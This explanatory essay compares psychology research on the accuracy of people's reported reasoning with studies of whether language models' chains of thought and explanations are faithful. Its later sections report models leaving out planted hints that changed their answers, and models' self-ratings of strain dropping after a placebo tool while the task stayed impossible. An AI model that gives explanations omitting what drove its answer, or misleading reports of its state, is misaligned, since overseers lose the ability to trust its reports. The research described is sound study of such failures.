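# What research on human decisions teaches about checking AI models' stated reasoning

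## Decision strategies, reports and the records that can check them

In process tracing, researchers record what a person does between seeing a problem and answering it, in order to infer how the person decided. Psychologists developed the method in the 1970s from research on problem solving. Political scientists use the same name for a different method, the study of causal mechanisms within a single case. The psychologists' data include what people say about their thinking, which facts they look up and in what order, where their eyes rest and, more recently, brain activity recorded by scanners. Much of the research has focused on how to tell whether people's explanations of how they made a choice are true.

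The same problem has come up with artificial intelligence. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can write out reasoning before it answers and explain the answer afterwards. Both read much like a careful person's account, and people who depend on the answer have to decide how far to believe them. The way to check an account, whether from a person or a model, is to compare it with another record of the decision. That requires a clear idea of what the account might be describing, so it helps to start with a decision small enough to work through by hand.

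### Three ways to choose a phone

A decision strategy is a rule for which information to look at, in what order, and how to turn it into a choice. Suppose a buyer is choosing among three phones, each scored from 0 to 10 on price, camera and battery. Higher scores are better, so a high price score means a cheap phone. The buyer cares most about price and least about battery, as the weights in the top row show.

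| Phone | Price (weight 0.5) | Camera (weight 0.3) | Battery (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 4 |

A buyer who uses weighted adding multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results for each phone and chooses the phone with the highest total. Phone A's total is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.5, against 6.2 for B and 6.4 for C, so this buyer chooses A. Researchers call such a rule compensatory, because a good camera and battery can make up for a poor price.

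A buyer who uses take-the-best picks the phone that scores best on the most important attribute, and goes on to the next attribute only to break a tie. The buyer never adds up scores, and here picks B. Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, introduced the rule for a different task, inferring from memory which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A person who recognises only one of the cities picks that one. A person who recognises both recalls the most reliable clue, such as whether the city has a football team in the top league, and stops there if it clearly favours one city. If it doesn't, the person tries the next clue, and guesses if the clues run out. The version for preferences drops the recognition step and keeps the early stop. In older work, this version is called the lexicographic rule.

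In elimination by aspects, the buyer starts with the most important attribute, rejects every phone that falls below a minimum, and repeats this with the next attribute until one phone remains. A minimum of 7 on price eliminates A, and a minimum of 5 on camera eliminates B. That leaves C, so the buyer never considers batteries. Three buyers with the same priorities therefore end up with three different phones by using different strategies.

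The fixed order in that last rule is a simplification. *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2015) quotes the original 1972 definition by the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which the buyer picks the next aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If the minimum for battery is 5, Tversky's version leads to C about 51 per cent of the time on this table, to B about 33 per cent and to A about 16 per cent. A buyer could therefore truthfully report "I eliminate by aspects" after choosing any of the three phones. The report could be checked against a single choice only if it also included the cut-offs and the order in which the buyer applied them.

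One reason to think people use the shortcuts is that they take little effort and often work. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) ran ten rules through thousands of simulated choices. They measured effort by counting the elementary steps each rule required, such as reading a score or comparing two scores. They measured accuracy on a scale where random choice gets 0 and weighted adding gets 1. When the weights were very unequal, the lexicographic rule reached about 0.9 with roughly 40 per cent of the effort of weighted adding. A tight limit on the number of steps changed the ranking. Elimination by aspects lost little accuracy, while weighted adding fell as low as 0.2 in one setting. A buyer who uses weighted adding to evaluate phones one at a time may run out of time before reaching the best one.

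In experiments, Payne and colleagues found that people changed strategy in broadly the ways the simulation suggested. Other studies had found people combining rules, for example by eliminating all but a few options and then adding up scores for the rest. Both behaviors make reports harder to check. A buyer may use weighted adding at home and elimination in a shop that is about to close, so an accurate description of the first purchase would be wrong for the second.

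### Why choices alone may not settle it

If phone A becomes cheaper, so that its price score rises from 6 to 9 and nothing else changes, weighted adding leads to A, with a total of 9. Take-the-best also leads to A, which now has the best price. Under elimination by aspects, all three phones pass on price and B fails on camera. The buyer then has to go on to the third cut-off, a minimum of 5 on battery, which removes C and leaves A.

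| Strategy | Choice when A scores 6 on price | Scores needed | Choice when A scores 9 on price | Scores needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | A | 9 | A | 9 |
| Take-the-best | B | 3 | A | 3 |
| Elimination by aspects | C | 5 | A | 8 |

A choice rules out some strategies, but it seldom leaves only one. If a buyer takes the cheaper version of phone A, the choice is consistent with an explanation based on any of the three rules, because that phone beats the others on everything. The original table has the same problem in a milder form. Adding up the unweighted scores also gives A (24 points against 17 and 18). A take-the-best buyer would choose C if they regarded a one-point difference in price as too small to matter, because B and C would then tie on price, A would drop out, and the camera would decide.

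The obvious remedy is to collect many choices, preferably among options for which the rival rules predict different choices. Structural modelling builds on this idea. The researcher records what information people had and what they chose, fits a statistical model that links the two, usually a linear regression, and interprets the fitted weights as the importance of each attribute. The method requires no data on how people got from the information to the choice, and it may be enough for predicting what they will choose next.

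It is weaker as evidence about how they chose. A buyer who looks only at price picks B from the first table. Weighted adding with weights of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 also leads to B, which scores 7.62, against 6.94 for C and 6.3 for A. A regression on this buyer's choices would correctly put nearly all the weight on price, but it would not show whether the buyer had multiplied or added anything.

Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing*, call models of this sort "as-if" models, meaning that people choose as if they were doing the calculation. A process model also claims that something like the calculation takes place. To show why the difference matters, they imagine an experiment on risky choices in which the choices fit prospect theory, which holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. The participants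 also talk about their thinking, but hardly ever mention reference points, gains or losses. They suspect that most researchers would keep the theory and disregard what the participants said. They accept this for an as-if model, but argue that for a process model what participants say should count as much as what they choose. They cite an eye-tracking study which concluded that prospect theory predicts choices well but that its assumptions about the process must be rejected.

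That argument seems right, but it leaves open whether participants who did not mention reference points didn't use them or used them without saying so. The experiment as described cannot separate these possibilities, but a second kind of process record might.

Process tracing supplies such records. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, define its data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations", and argue that these matter most where rival theories propose different mechanisms but predict similar choices. The table with the cheaper phone A is such a case. A take-the-best buyer needs only three of the nine scores, so a record of what the buyer looked at could easily distinguish that strategy from weighted adding. Elimination by aspects needs eight, so it is harder to distinguish from weighted adding by counting the scores the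 buyer looked at. The order of looking would help, since a buyer using weighted adding would probably go through one phone at a time, and a buyer using elimination one attribute at a time.

### The records on each side

Evidence about how a person makes a decision comes in roughly three kinds: reports, traces of information search, and choices. A report may be a sentence of explanation, a set of stated weights, or a verbal protocol, which is a transcript of what someone says about their thinking during the task (concurrent) or after it (retrospective). A search trace records which pieces of information a person looked up, in what order and for how long. To get one, an experimenter might hide the nine phone scores behind boxes on a screen and log each box the buyer opens, or leave the scores visible and track the buyer's eyes.

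A language model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations whose settings come from training on text. It takes in text, computes a likely next fragment, adds that fragment to the text, and repeats. The same procedure produces answers, reasoning and explanations. The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer, presented as reasoning. Because each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, the chain of thought can affect the answer. A model can also write an explanation after the answer, as a buyer can when a friend asks about the new phone.

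Two other records do not depend on the model's account of itself. The first is the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text. People cannot interpret these numbers directly, so researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that extracts one piece of information from them, such as which phone the final answer will name. The second is the tool-use log, which is available when the model works as an agent that can run searches, issue commands and open files. The software around the model records those operations in the log.

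If each phone's price, camera and battery specifications are in separate files, the log will show whether the model opened the battery files, much as a search trace would for a person. If someone instead pastes the whole table into the question, all nine scores enter the network together and there are no lookups to record. An investigator then has to examine the model's activations, or change a score and see whether the answer changes.

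### What it takes for a report to be true

In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) identify a lack of veridicality as one way a report can mislead. Veridicality is how accurately a report matches the process it describes. A report can fail by omission, leaving out steps that happened, or by commission, including steps that did not. A phone buyer who says "I went for the cheapest" but also rejected one phone for its battery commits an error of omission. A buyer who looked only at prices but claims to have balanced camera against battery commits an error of commission. Russo and colleagues regard invented steps as usually the more serious fault, because they look just like real ones in the analysis.

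The other is reactivity, which occurs when reporting or recording a process changes it. A buyer who would normally have grabbed the cheapest phone may, when asked to think aloud, start comparing cameras to have something to report. The transcript could then accurately describe a decision that the buyer would not have made in silence. Russo and colleagues put the test for reactivity first because there is little point in asking whether a report matches the process if reporting has already altered it. Recording can also distort the process, and Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues note in the 2017 survey that for most process-tracing methods nobody has systematically studied how much.

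Any test of veridicality also needs a criterion, an independent record or fitted model against which to judge the report. Russo and colleagues point out that the ideal criterion, a perfectly valid and detailed measure of the underlying process, does not exist. Real criteria can be wrong. Suppose a buyer reports using take-the-best on price, but the search trace shows that the buyer opened all nine boxes. The report may be false, or the buyer may have decided on price and looked at the rest out of curiosity. In the second case, the mistake is to assume that people use everything they look at. A mismatch means that the report, the record, or the link the researcher drew between them is wrong, possibly more than one of these, and finding out which takes further evidence.

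Experimenters can get a firmer criterion by creating part of the process themselves. They introduce an influence, called a planted cause, so that they can learn its effect on the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson relied heavily on such experiments in 1977, when they questioned whether people can observe their own higher mental processes at all.

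A report can be accurate even if the reporter has no special access to how it made the decision. If a student says that price mattered most in choosing a phone, a stranger might have guessed the same from general knowledge about students and phones. An observer control therefore compares the reporter's accuracy about itself with that of an outsider who sees the same behaviour. Only accuracy beyond the outsider's is evidence of special access.

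For language models, the usual term is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what produced the answer. It is close to veridicality, and researchers contrast it with plausibility, which is how sensible and convincing the explanation sounds to a reader. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals, and stresses that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process. Suppose a model recommends the cheaper phone A "for its balance of price, camera and battery", and the phone does have that balance. The explanation is still unfaithful if the price score alone produced the recommendation, and rereading it would not reveal the fault. Asking people to rate the quality of explanations does not solve this problem, because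 their ratings mostly measure plausibility.

Measures of faithfulness also need a criterion, and the criterion's problems affect the measures. Part of Sun's thesis is a framework for testing whether existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness are reliable.

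## Explanations tested by planting a cause

Researchers can test people's explanations by planting a cause, such as a hint or a particular order of options. The explanations are incomplete if the cause changes what people choose and nobody mentions it, and inaccurate if people cite the cause when it made no difference.

### Stockings and detergent

The best-known experiments of this sort come from *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one, they asked 52 passers-by in a store which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson found the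 effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the clothes.

In another of their experiments, the planted cause was a list of word pairs. The 81 participants, all students, learned the list and later gave the first answer that came to mind when asked, for example, to name a detergent. Learning the pair "ocean-moon" was supposed to make them more likely to say Tide. All eight cues of this kind made the target answer more common, raising its frequency from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect.

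Other participants confused cause and effect. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who behaved warmly in one version and coldly in the other. Those who saw the cold version disliked him, and most also found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, and denied that disliking him had affected how they rated his accent.

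People also cited things that had made no difference. In one experiment, 152 students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some read a version that included a passage about a baby's messy crib, and others read it without the passage. The passage had no detectable effect on how moving they found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read it said it had added to the impact. Nisbett and Wilson found a similar pattern in a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Many solved the problem soon after Maier casually set one cord swinging. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

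Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a decision may not be recalling how they made it. Someone asked why they enjoyed a party, for example, might think about why people generally enjoy parties, decide it was the company, and check only that nobody they strongly disliked was there. The answer comes from a theory of cause and effect common in their culture. It is right when the theory fits the case, and wrong when the real influence is something few people would think of, such as an item's position on a table.

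If that is correct, outsiders should explain people's decisions as well as the people themselves do. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and then estimated how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file made the same estimates from a one-line description of each fact.

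| Rating | Correlation between participants' and observers' estimates | Correlation between participants' estimates and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. Participants were very accurate about intelligence, where the culture has clear ideas about what should count, but their accuracy was close to zero for everything else. Observers did slightly better on intelligence, with a correlation of 0.98, and about as badly on the rest.

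Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also accepted that some people might have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and that people might report more accurately if someone interrupted them during a decision and coached them to pay attention to it.

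### Whether a group result can show that one person is wrong

The word-pair result compares groups, which limits what it can show about any one student. Suppose 100 students learn the cue "ocean-moon" and 100 do not, and 20 in the first group name Tide, compared with 10 in the second. About 10 of the 20 would have named Tide without the cue, but nobody can tell which 10. A student who says "my mother uses Tide" may be one of them. Even a student influenced by the cue could be right that the mother's use of Tide mattered, because the cue may have worked only on people who already knew the brand from home.

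Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate, by the same subtraction, how many students the cues had influenced. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by that estimate. The result ranged from 0 to 244 per cent across the eight target words. At 244 per cent, more than twice as many students reported an influence as the cue had probably affected.

Smith and Miller, in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), objected that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them inaccessible to participants. In a comparison between groups, for example, the cause is a difference between two conditions, but each participant meets only one of them. Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, presented a similar complaint as a mock recipe for proving that people lack self-insight. The researcher deceives people, puts them in separate groups and asks them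 to identify the manipulation. When they fail, the researcher concludes that they do not understand their own behaviour.

Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own mental processes. The correlations in the table were poorly suited to detecting this access because they compare averages over many participants, across only five facts. They could easily hide individuals who knew what had influenced them.

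The group objection is reasonable, but the experiment still shows that some people were wrong to deny that position affected their choice, although it can't show which people. If position had made no difference, people would have chosen the pairs on the far right and far left about equally often. The gap means that many people chose a pair they would have passed over in another spot, and almost all of them denied that position had influenced them.

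The comparison with observers is weaker evidence. Someone who remembers weighing the applicant's credentials and an outsider who guesses that credentials matter will give the same answer, so equal accuracy does not show that both used the same method. Adair and Spinner likewise argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that relying on this similarity confounds the test. The psychologist Peter White saw no good way to establish how much introspective access goes into a report, and concluded in 1987 that the original proposal was "at present untestable" (quoted in Johansson, Hall and colleagues, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, 2006). White's own hypothesis was that remembering the events of a decision makes reports more accurate, but a reanalysis of his data in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson*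 (1987) found no support for it.

The shoppers in the stocking experiment may have reported their reasons correctly. Newell and Shanks argue this in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), crediting Smith and Miller with the argument. People usually look at goods one at a time, from left to right. Suppose a shopper's rule is to prefer the current pair if it is no worse than the last one. With four identical pairs, this rule leads to the pair on the far right. A shopper who gives quality as the reason is then describing the rule correctly, and position matters only because it set the order of inspection. Similarly, they argue, someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one is not under the unconscious influence of the day of the week. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related argument, that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process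 with the process itself. Newell and Shanks also note that later studies did find people outdoing observers.

This seems a fair defence of the shopper's honesty, but it doesn't make the explanation reliable for other people. A store manager who heard that the right-hand pair was chosen for its quality might mistakenly order more of it. The shopper's answer could be true if the question was about the rule they used, but false if it was about what would have changed their choice.

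Researchers may also have asked for reasons too late. Drawing on earlier discussions that include Ericsson and Simon (1980), Newell and Shanks want researchers to ask about a decision while people are making it or as soon as possible afterwards, before they forget. Delay is a bigger problem for the word-pair study, in which students explained a series of answers after finishing the task, than for the stocking study, in which people gave their reasons as soon as they announced a choice. Nisbett and Wilson agreed that delay should make reports worse, but most of the people they discuss had answered within minutes or even seconds.

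### Swapping the choice

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals explaining choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times in each session, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden card to hand over the other face instead. People noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent when swaps they later said they had noticed are included.

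In the remaining cases, people accepted the wrong photograph and mostly explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that could not have been true of their original choice, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, such as a smile when the woman in the wrong photograph looked solemn. Some explanations were too general to match to either face. Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence between explanations of real and swapped choices.

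Here the planted item comes after the decision, so it cannot have caused the decision. The experimenter gives participants a false record of their choice, such as a photo of a face they didn't choose, and tests whether their explanation matches that record or the actual decision. If a participant cites a feature that only the swapped face has, that explanation is wrong, and the experimenter can show this without averaging over a group.

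It is less clear whether people make up explanations in the same way for choices that nobody has tampered with. Johansson and colleagues mention this possibility but call it a radical reading. For an ordinary choice, nobody knows the true reasons, so there is little to compare the explanation with. In a follow-up with 80 people, who noticed 27.5 per cent of the swaps, Johansson and colleagues compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 of real ones. They counted words and used software that maps similarities in meaning, and found very few differences. This shows that a reader could not reliably pick out the false explanations by their wording, but not that the explanations of real choices were false too.

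The effect extends beyond faces. Hall and colleagues (*Magic at the Marketplace*, 2010) secretly switched jams and teas that people had just chosen. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even for jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people could do better with help. They repeated the experiment with 30 people, using photographs from the follow-up study. After most of the swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons, as before. For one swap per person, the participant received the photograph face down and was interviewed for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over. The interviewer took the participant back to the moment when the two faces appeared and asked what they had looked at first, what happened next and how they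 knew that they had decided, but never asked why they had chosen the face. People detected 80 per cent of the swaps after these interviews (20 of 25), against 33 per cent without them (16 of 48).

Those totals include people who identified the swap only after the experimenter had explained the trick. If we count only people who noticed as soon as they saw the photograph, the figures are 8 of 25 and 5 of 48, still a threefold difference. The interviewers also knew which photographs had been swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewers had made no suggestions about the faces, but a transcript would not include nonverbal cues such as an encouraging look.

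A larger gap separates the result from their conclusion that people can gain access to their own decision processes. Detecting a swap shows that someone remembers which face they picked, but not that they are right about why they picked it. One participant described looking at a face as a whole and then zooming in on the mouth, which an eye tracker could have checked but the swap could not. Even so, the result suggests that a quick "why?" is a poor test of what people can report. Nisbett and Wilson had left this possibility open by conceding that coaching might help.

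### The same design with language models

An experimenter can ask a language model the same question with and without the planted cause, whereas a shopper cannot forget the stockings and choose again. Suppose a model recommends phone A from a table of phones, but recommends phone B when the only change is an added remark that the user likes B. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the remark changed the recommendation in this case. An explanation that mentions only price and cameras leaves out that cause, and the experimenter can show this without comparing groups.

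Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023 and found that models' explanations could omit features of the question that had influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues took the cases where a planted influence changed the answer and checked whether the model mentioned that influence.

That kind of score is easy to misread, because a model could get a perfect score by mentioning every added phrase. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, therefore also count the cases where the phrase changed nothing. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation would then mention the secrecy.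 Across a set of questions, the researchers calculate the correlation between whether the phrase changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

The two ways of scoring can give very different results. Suppose two models each get 100 questions with an added phrase, and the phrase changes each model's answer to 50 of them.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions when the phrase changed the answer | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
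| Mentions when the phrase changed nothing | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Correlation between influence and mention | 0 | 0.52 |

Model X mentions 80 per cent of the phrases that mattered, and Model Y only 60 per cent. But X also mentions 80 per cent of the irrelevant phrases, so a reader learns nothing from its explanations about which phrases mattered. The correlation is (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)), where a and b are the numbers of influential phrases that the model did and did not mention, and c and d are the same numbers for phrases without influence. For Y this is 1,250 / 2,385, or 0.52. Even this measure is fairly lenient, because an explanation can repeat the word "secretly" without identifying the word as the reason for the answer.

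Cheah and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to give more accurate explanations through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. An explanation scored a point if it mentioned a phrase that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions outside the training data. If half the phrases matter and both kinds of error are equally common, a correlation of 0.664 means that about one explanation in six is still wrong.

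The researchers also trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether a phrase had changed their answer. The models became fairly good at this, with correlations above 0.66, yet their explanations still didn't mention the phrases. A model that omits an influence from its explanation may therefore still be able to report it when asked directly. A different model trained on the same examples might predict the changes just as well, so the yes-or-no result is evidence of special self-knowledge only if it beats such an observer control.

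The benefits of the reinforcement learning carried over poorly from one kind of planted cause to another. After training on random phrases, Llama3.1-8B became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of remarks about the user's view, but Qwen3-8B did not. Training on such remarks did not help either model disclose the influence of random phrases. This weakens the case that the trained models are more faithful in general. The researchers rewarded almost exactly what they later measured, so a model could have learned to comment on a familiar type of insertion without disclosing much else.

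In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, Szeider (2026) tested what models report about their own condition while they work. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were among the most capable models available in late 2025. Each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7 with every action. Each could also call a tool that was described as a reset for "elevated processing strain" but did nothing.

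After the models used the tool, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although the task remained impossible. The drops ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ratings fell less when the tool had a neutral description. To find out which words mattered, Szeider kept the soothing description but gave the tool a plainer reply, and the ratings still fell by 1.29 points. An instruction to ignore such language did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

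The models chose when to call the tool, so if they tended to call it when their ratings were unusually high, some of the fall would have happened anyway. That cannot be the whole explanation, because models with the soothing tool also gave lower ratings over entire sessions than models with the neutral one.

Szeider held the state of the task fixed, but the tool's description was part of the model's input, so changing it also changed the state of the network. The ratings could therefore be faithful to some internal state that the wording had changed, as Szeider accepts. Either way, the ratings would have misled someone who wanted to know whether the work was going well.

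### What a planted cause can miss

Rerunning a question shows what a planted cause did in a single case only if the model's answers are stable. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a model can answer an identical question differently each time, and that removing a comma can change the answer. Cheah and colleagues reduced the variation between identical runs by having the model always choose its most likely next fragment. In everyday use, models often choose among likely fragments partly at random. Suppose a model picks phone B in 10 of 100 runs without a hint and in 30 of 100 runs with it. About 20 of the 30 answers are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which 20. This is the same difficulty as with the Tide answers, but within a single model.

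When an added phrase changes a model's answer, the cause may be the disruption to the text rather than the phrase's meaning. Researchers could test this by adding an irrelevant phrase of similar length in the same place and measuring how often that changes the answer.

Some influences are real but too weak to change the answer. In the choice among three phones, weighted adding gave phone A 7.5 and phone B 6.2. If B's camera score rises from 4 to 8, B's total becomes 7.4 and A still wins. The new score nearly changed the choice, but a test that looks only for changed answers would record no influence and would count any mention of B's camera in the explanation as an error. The same thing happens when a hint points to an answer the model would have given anyway. One solution is to measure how far the hint shifts the probability of each answer. Cheah and colleagues describe earlier work by Siegel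 and colleagues that compares what explanations mention with this kind of graded influence.

The design cannot detect causes that nobody thought to plant. Nisbett and Wilson discovered the position effect only because another idea had failed, and most of the influences they expected had no effect. Researchers who plant hints for a language model are also unlikely to guess everything that sways it. Their choice of hints also affects the results. Participants in the job-applicant experiment accurately reported what influenced their ratings of intelligence, where the influences were obvious, but not what influenced their less obvious judgments of liking. A model's disclosure rate could vary just as much with the type of hint, so a rate from one set of planted causes does not estimate how often the model's everyday explanations are complete.

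## Thinking aloud and whether it changes the thinking

In most of the experiments described so far, people explained themselves after they had answered. Asking them to talk while they work leaves less time for forgetting. The resulting record, called a concurrent verbal protocol, is probably the closest human counterpart to a model's chain of thought. The main worry is that talking may change how the person solves the problem, an effect called reactivity.

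### Saying a thought and explaining it

The usual defence of the method comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They point out that psychologists already rely on what people say whenever they record an answer, and argue that other reports can be data too, given a theory of how people produce them. Their theory centres on short-term memory, which holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person is attending to. New items displace old ones, and only some of the old ones reach long-term memory, where the person may not find them again. People who think aloud voice items while they are still in short-term memory, so they don't have to search for them later or work out what they must have been.

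Someone multiplying 17 by 45, for example, may at various points have in mind a 7, a carried 3, the intermediate product 315 and the answer, 765. They can say any of these aloud, but they can't say how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35, because that fact comes from long-term memory without intermediate steps. Similarly, as people become fluent in a procedure through practice, its steps stop passing through short-term memory, so the transcript includes fewer of them.

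The theory distinguishes three levels of verbalisation by how much extra work the speaker has to do.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says words that are already in mind | "Carry the three" | None |
| 2 | Puts something non-verbal into words | Naming shapes in a visual puzzle | Slower, but with the same steps |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for each move | The steps may change |

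This is why an experimenter may ask people to say what they are thinking, but not to explain why. A phone buyer who mutters "eight, seven, six" while looking at prices is voicing numbers already in mind. If the experimenter asks why price matters so much, the buyer has to find a reason. That reason may never have been part of the decision, and looking for it could change the choice.

Experiments with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which people move a stack of discs from peg to peg, support this. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith in which some people had to state a reason for every move. They solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves than the others and later did better on a harder version. In a follow-up by Wilder and Harvey, people who gave their reasons only in their heads needed as few moves as those who gave them aloud. The improvement therefore seems to have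 come from looking for reasons rather than from speaking.

Ericsson and Simon used the same distinction to answer Nisbett and Wilson. They argued that participants in Nisbett and Wilson's studies had to guess because the questions were about things they had never attended to. Ericsson and Simon also warned against leading questions. A person who answers yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" may not remember using X. The evidence is better if the person mentions X without being asked.

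For tasks that met their conditions, Ericsson and Simon cited several comparisons with silent groups. In a 1973 study by Karpf, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature of a pair of letters, such as size or colour, determined the right answer. They solved about as many problems as 20 silent people, but took about 50 per cent longer. Ericsson's study of a sliding-tile puzzle had less clear results. On the first few problems, people who thought aloud made more moves than silent people, who seem to have planned further ahead. But the people thinking aloud told an experimenter which tile to move, while the silent group sat alone and pressed keys, and Ericsson and Simon attributed the gap to such differences in procedure.

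That may be right, but it shows how hard the theory is to refute. Ericsson and Simon even suggest treating any change in performance as a clue to how people do the task. A researcher who finds that talking altered performance can then conclude that the task must have involved something people do not normally put into words. A fair test has to classify the tasks as safe or risky before anyone sees the results.

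### Four tasks and a silent control

Russo and colleagues ran such a test in 1989, using two tasks that the theory classed as safe and two that it classed as doubtful. In the gambles task, one of the safe ones, people had to choose the option with the higher expected payoff. One choice was between a 32 per cent chance of $6.90 and a 54 per cent chance of $4.30. The expected payoffs are about $2.21 and $2.32, so the second option is correct, but anyone who went for the bigger prize would choose the first. The other safe task was solving five-letter anagrams such as GORRI (rigor).

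The doubtful tasks were mentally adding three three-digit numbers and solving Raven's matrices, in which people find the missing figure in a pattern. In a 1984 book, Ericsson and Simon had warned that talking might disrupt tasks that fill short-term memory, as mental addition does. To think aloud while solving Raven's matrices, people must turn pictures into words.

The 24 participants, all students, practised each way of reporting in an opening session, then did one task in each of four more sessions. Each participant did one task in silence, one while thinking aloud, and two with a report immediately after each problem. In the think-aloud task, the experimenters asked participants only to think aloud, and had to prompt them with "Please tell me what you are thinking" about once in 50 problems.

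| Task | Status under the theory | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent | Average time, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Safe | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 seconds | 41.2 seconds |
| Anagrams | Safe | No reliable change | 14.2 seconds | 20.4 seconds |
| Mental addition | Doubtful | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 seconds | 15.9 seconds |
| Raven's matrices | Doubtful | No reliable change | 35.8 seconds | 38.4 seconds |

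Thinking aloud slowed people down on all four tasks, although the slowdowns on addition and Raven's matrices were too small to be statistically reliable. Accuracy rose on a task where talking should have had no effect, and did not change on one where an effect seemed more likely. Russo and colleagues concluded that the theory was not yet enough to guarantee that talking leaves a task unchanged, and that researchers should check by adding a group that works silently.

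The main evidence against the theory comes from the gambles. The theory's warning about memory load accounts for the drop in performance on addition problems. The results on Raven's matrices count against the theory only if the patterns are hard to describe, because the 1980 version predicts that talking about easily described pictures will only slow people down.

The gambles result is also based on few people. Each accuracy figure comes from 270 answers by only six people, and the six who thought aloud about gambles were not the six who did them silently. The analysis allowed for some people being better than others in general, but it could not fully allow for someone being especially good at multiplication. A gap of 20 points is large enough to take seriously, but I would want to see it repeated.

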